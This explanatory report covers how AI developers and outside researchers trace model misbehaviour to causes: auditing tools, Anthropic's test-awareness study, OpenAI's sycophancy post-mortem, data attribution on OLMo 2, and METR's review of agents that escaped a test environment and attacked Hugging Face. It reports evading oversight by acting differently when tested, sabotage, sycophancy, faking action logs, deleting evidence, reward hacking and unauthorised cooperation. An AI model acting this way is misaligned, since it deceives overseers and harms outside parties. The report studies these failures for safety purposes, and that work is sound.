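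The agent usually reports its conclusion to a developer, who has to decide whether to retrain the model or delay a release. The developer can't reread everything the agent read, so the agent should supply evidence that is quick to check. A prompt that reliably triggers the fault is ideal, because the developer can run it. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder is less useful, because the developer would have to trust both the tool and the agent's interpretation of the sentence.

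### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, because training a model intensively on one odd behaviour can leave traces throughout its activations, even when the prompt is about something else. An investigator can then look for concepts in the activations that have nothing to do with the prompt. If the model was trained not to reveal a secret word, this can be enough to identify the word.

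Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Adding output from sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (which answer questions about activations) to the transcript did not improve its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the descriptions from natural language autoencoders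 explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the prompt change altered the behaviour.

This result covers only faults that a developer can investigate by editing the prompt, and a developer hardly needs the tools for those. An AI agent can do the editing and testing for about $1 to $2 per behaviour, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The tools might still help with questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. But nobody can check the tools' answers to those questions directly, so it is worrying that they failed on the questions that can be checked.

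*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the success of auditing tools depends on the way a flaw was planted. The researchers gave models of about a billion parameters three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the tools' success still varied greatly between methods. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were usually much harder to detect when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The pattern may differ in larger models.

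Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models to deny them. Many natural flaws, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, are easy to see. Investigators do much better when the model doesn't hide its flaw. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and the person and agent identified all three.

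The pair also correctly judged the other two models harmless. AuditBench can't test whether investigators recognise a harmless model, because all 56 of its models have something to find and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. A developer who acts on a false alarm could delay a good model, or retrain it to remove a fault it doesn't have.

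## How AI companies have used explanations in training and after incidents

When an AI company investigates a fault that nobody planted, it has no known answer to check its explanation against. But it usually has the model's weights, the training data and copies of earlier versions, so it can test the explanation in ways that outsiders can't. The few investigations that companies have published differ widely in the evidence they used and in how thoroughly the companies checked their conclusions.

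### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests

Shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model often responded to safety tests by remarking that the scenario looked like a test or by refusing to take part. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports such responses in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up scenarios and talks to the model. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version, which made such remarks unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

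These remarks made the test results harder to trust, because models that call a scenario a test rarely do anything harmful in it. Excluding the transcripts with such remarks would have solved the problem only if the model always mentioned its suspicions. Anthropic therefore wanted to know whether unspoken suspicion also affected the model's behaviour, and what the model would do without it.

The researchers first looked at what had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared the strength of its components in an early version of the model and the final one. On prompts meant to elicit misbehaviour, several of the ten components that had strengthened most were related to fake or fictional content. For one set of prompts, the researchers excluded the model's replies from the measurement,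 so its own remarks about tests couldn't explain the increase.

The same top-ten lists included components for colons in data files and for the structure of C# code. The researchers picked the components that seemed relevant, and another team might have picked different ones.

They also used a method that exaggerates the difference between two models. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the method adjusts these scores:

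amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

The text comes from the new model when α is 0, and the difference between the models doubles when α is 1. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the resulting text described scenarios as tests more often and earlier. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 had analysed a scenario without questioning it, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model. The suspicion may have been present in Sonnet 4.5 but too weak to appear in its answer.

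In the main experiment, the researchers suppressed the model's suspicion. They chose 14 directions in its activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder components, and four were differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed one direction at a time and ran the tests again.

| Test | Called it a test, normally | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, with suppression |
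|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations similar to those used in training (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal, although the researchers acknowledge that the intervention might instead have damaged the model's reasoning.

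To check whether pushing the model had simply damaged it, the researchers pushed it along ten randomly chosen components with the same strength, and it took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the effect was specific to the ten selected components. It is weaker evidence about the four directions from paired prompts, which the researchers had not adjusted to the same strength. The figure of about 9% is also the highest of 14 results, so chance may have raised it somewhat.

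To see how much unspoken suspicion mattered when nobody intervened, the researchers took 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of four of the components predicted which of these replies were harmful only slightly better than chance, so unspoken suspicion seems to explain a small part of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

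Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier models partly, but not only, because it recognised tests. Even with the most effective suppression of that recognition, it took harmful actions less often than Sonnet 4, which took them in about 11% of the temptation scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic released the model and said that its tests urgently needed to be more realistic.

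The model's remarks alone would have justified making the tests more realistic. The internal analysis also estimated how much the tests might have overstated the model's safety, which matters more when deciding whether to release it. The later audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 lacked this kind of estimate, according to cheema.

The problem has since grown. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that one can largely tell tests from real use by its internal activity. This has had a modest effect on its behaviour so far.

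### Why an update made GPT-4o sycophantic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and sometimes encourage their anger or impulsive plans. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could do all of this without knowing the cause, but it needed an explanation to avoid repeating the mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains why the training produced this behaviour and why the company released the model anyway. It draws on training records, test results and testers' comments, and includes no analysis of the model's internals.

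The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if nobody alters the main signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If they make up 40%, the honest reply gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher once ratings make up more than about 29% of the total, and training would then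 make the model more flattering.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI barely tested it. Restoring the old version confirmed that the update was responsible, but couldn't show which change caused the problem because it reversed them all at once. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the ratings by training one version without them and another in which they were the only change. It reported no such comparison, and called its explanation an early assessment.

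The account of the release decision is more reliable, because OpenAI's staff had made the decision themselves and could describe what they knew. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI didn't require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

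OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. These changes should help even if the explanation about ratings is wrong, because a good test will detect sycophancy whatever its cause.

OpenAI had published a shorter explanation a few days earlier. A thread on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes its key statement, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Simon Willison, a software developer, called that explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer one and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The longer explanation described how OpenAI builds and tests its updates, so other developers could look for the same weaknesses in their own process.

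Users had different needs. In another forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple list of changes before each update and a way to postpone or decline it. This user couldn't change the training rewards, but with that choice could have kept using the old version for important work. OpenAI admitted that it had said too little in its release notes and promised to include known limitations in future.

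### Which training data taught a model to comply

A developer who suspects that training data caused a model's behaviour has to find the responsible examples among hundreds of thousands. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a way to look for them that takes fairly little compute. Frank Xiao, then in a research mentoring programme, and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire published it in April 2026. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

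One study examined OLMo 2, a language model from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and intermediate versions as well as the final weights. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter version had begun to comply with some harmful requests when they included a word limit. It refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time.

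The habit appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. The version from just before this stage refused both requests. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to know which of the 378,000 pairs had caused the change.

They first collected 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They fed both answers to the earlier version, averaged its activations over each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences over all 150 prompts gave them a probe, which represents the change in behaviour as a direction. They then did the same subtraction for every training pair and measured how closely the two directions matched:

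probe = average of (activations for the later version's answer − activations for the earlier version's answer)

pair = activations for the accepted answer − activations for the rejected answer

match = (probe · pair) ÷ (length of probe × length of pair)

A match of 1 means the pair pushes the model in exactly the direction it changed, and −1 means the pair pushes it in exactly the opposite direction. The highest match was 0.59. In the five best-matching pairs, the accepted answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected answer refused it, while in the five worst-matching pairs the accepted answer refused and the rejected answer complied.

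Finally, they changed the data and retrained the model from the earlier version. They tested the results on 120 harmful requests with added instructions, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 best-matching pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
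| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests; slightly worse at maths |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No significant change in maths |

Retraining is a much stronger check than OpenAI's rollback, because it changes only the suspected cause. The researchers also compared their probe with a language model that judged the toxicity of each answer, and with a method that estimated each pair's influence from the changes it would make to the model's weights. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but the probe did better when they removed 30,000.

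Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the weight-based method and $500 with the language-model judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe, which required 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers started with 8,000 prompts and generated and scored 100 answers to each, with and without the extra instruction, from both versions of the model. If that means 100 answers in each of the four cases, they scored 3.2 million answers in total. The weight-based method also needed the 150 prompts, but the language-model judge didn't.

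Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled, but swapping also gives the model thousands of new examples that favour refusal, which could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs were not at fault. The 84% result came from a variant of the probe that finds pairs similar to any one of the 150 examples. Each ranking method gave a different set of four models to remove, so any claim that four particular models caused the behaviour depends heavily on the method.

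The probe can find the pairs that taught the model to comply, but a developer also has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and so which pairs are bad. In one of the best-matching pairs, the accepted response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some companies would want their model to write.

A developer could build a probe from the coding agent's false and honest reports on the same piece of work, then look for training pairs in which the accepted answer announced success without evidence. The developer would first have to know about the false reports. Xiao and Aranguri also tried grouping prompts and training pairs automatically, to discover unwanted behaviours without knowing what to look for. They found from the groups that compliance with harmful requests had increased, but they don't claim that this method would have led them to the effect of the extra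 instruction.

Other research gives this approach mixed support. *Concept Influence* (2026) argues mathematically that simple probe methods approximate a more computationally demanding form of data attribution. On a real post-training dataset, it found the probes competitive with that form and 20 times faster. But the post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested methods, including variants of Goodfire's, for removing broad behaviours from a model by filtering its training data. Removing the highest-ranked documents often worked less well than removing documents at random.

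The behaviour in OLMo 2 was narrow, and each training pair contrasted compliance directly with refusal. Documents throughout the training data may teach a broad behaviour, so a model may still learn it after a developer removes a tenth of them. A ranking of suspicious documents is only a guess about the cause until a developer has retrained the model without them.

Goodfire has since worked on finding such problems before training begins. It reports in *Predictive data debugging* that its predictions account for about 90% of the variation in what a model learns, and it is building these techniques into Silico, its commercial platform. Accurate predictions could save developers a training run, but customers would need to check them on their own data. Anyone with enough computing power can at least repeat the OLMo 2 experiment, because Ai2 has published everything needed. Ai2 (2026) has also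 promoted the work as an example of what open training data makes possible.

### What investigators knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated, published a technical report, and invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers published their findings in August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

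The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. This is far more than OpenAI's customers see. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

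To test how complete their evidence was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity they were looking for. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, which made it harder to tell what led to what, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

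In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out others that had left no trace. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, though it and METR may be referring to different logs. A developer who relies on such records should keep a copy where the agent can't reach it.

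There was too much material for anyone to read in full, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive.

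GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. METR spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the investigation, and concluded that people could not have done similar work in the time available.

The outside researchers also had limited freedom to publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the raw chain of thought, while the private report had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also said it worried that treating companies harshly would discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected some of its decisions about the text.

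The outsiders could study what the agents wrote during the incident, but the largest gap was training, which was outside their scope. OpenAI had the training records, and used language models to review the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It concluded that training had sometimes rewarded unintended shortcuts, and that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model. It also found that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

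These findings fit OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it. Cheating could have increased for some other reason while the rewards stayed the same. A stronger test would be to remove the rewards for shortcuts, repeat part of the training and check whether the behaviour still appeared. The reviews also relied largely on the chain of thought, which can leave out things that influenced a model.

An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain situations, which might explain why they cooperated during the incident. METR could not investigate this explanation. OpenAI's own review found that agents had occasionally cooperated without permission during training, and OpenAI now believes this behaviour came from their training in teamwork. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings,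 but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

METR also could not determine whether the main model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, would have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data. A deployment engineer would want to know this before choosing one of those products.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks future investigations should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether a company's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

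OpenAI tested some of its remedies. When it gave agents the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. This result is useful to deployment engineers, who can change instructions. But a model may keep a habit from training and stop showing it only under certain instructions, so the result is weak evidence that OpenAI has found the cause.

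OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring from internal coding work to training and safety tests. It wants to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one, especially if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

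### What companies leave unpublished

Companies don't publish a representative sample of their investigations. OpenAI had to explain GPT-4o's sycophancy because users had noticed it, and the Hugging Face incident because another company had been attacked. Anthropic and Goodfire chose to publish work that had produced clear results. If a company ran ten investigations and published only the three that found a cause, readers would see no failures. The post on data filtering is a rare report of a method that didn't work, and may be more useful to a developer choosing a method than another report of success.

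Even a complete account of an investigation rarely compares the method used with other methods. Goodfire compared its probe with two rival methods and with removing pairs at random. Anthropic compared its chosen components with random ones, but it didn't ask a second team to judge the same model without looking at its internals, so we can't tell whether such a team would have made the same release decision.

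The period after an incident is also a poor test of the explanation. OpenAI has changed its network security, monitoring and training since July 2026, and any of these changes could prevent a similar incident even if the explanation is wrong.

### Root causes and outside researchers

Anthropic now treats finding the causes of misbehaviour as a main task of its interpretability team. Lindsey announced the team's new priorities in December 2026. One reason for them was that Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it. The team also wants to explain its findings in terms the public can understand.

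The other practical priority is monitoring. Anthropic wants to read activations, in training and after release, to catch misbehaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's output. A reliable warning may be enough for monitoring, but an investigator needs to know what to change in the next model.

Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows that a first explanation can be far from a root cause. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a security failure and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Developers can use these descriptions to decide what to test for, but not to identify which data or rewards caused the behaviour. Anthropic had already begun making changes while its detailed analysis continued, and was planning an independent review by METR. Starting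 early was sensible because closing a security hole doesn't require an account of the model's reasoning.

Outside researchers are starting to get longer access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all study AI models, would work inside the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, which will largely determine whether it can trace a behaviour to its cause. Goodfire could do this with OLMo 2 because it had the training data and could retrain the model, but training was outside the scope of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers could make the published record more representative by reporting how many investigations they began and how many found nothing.
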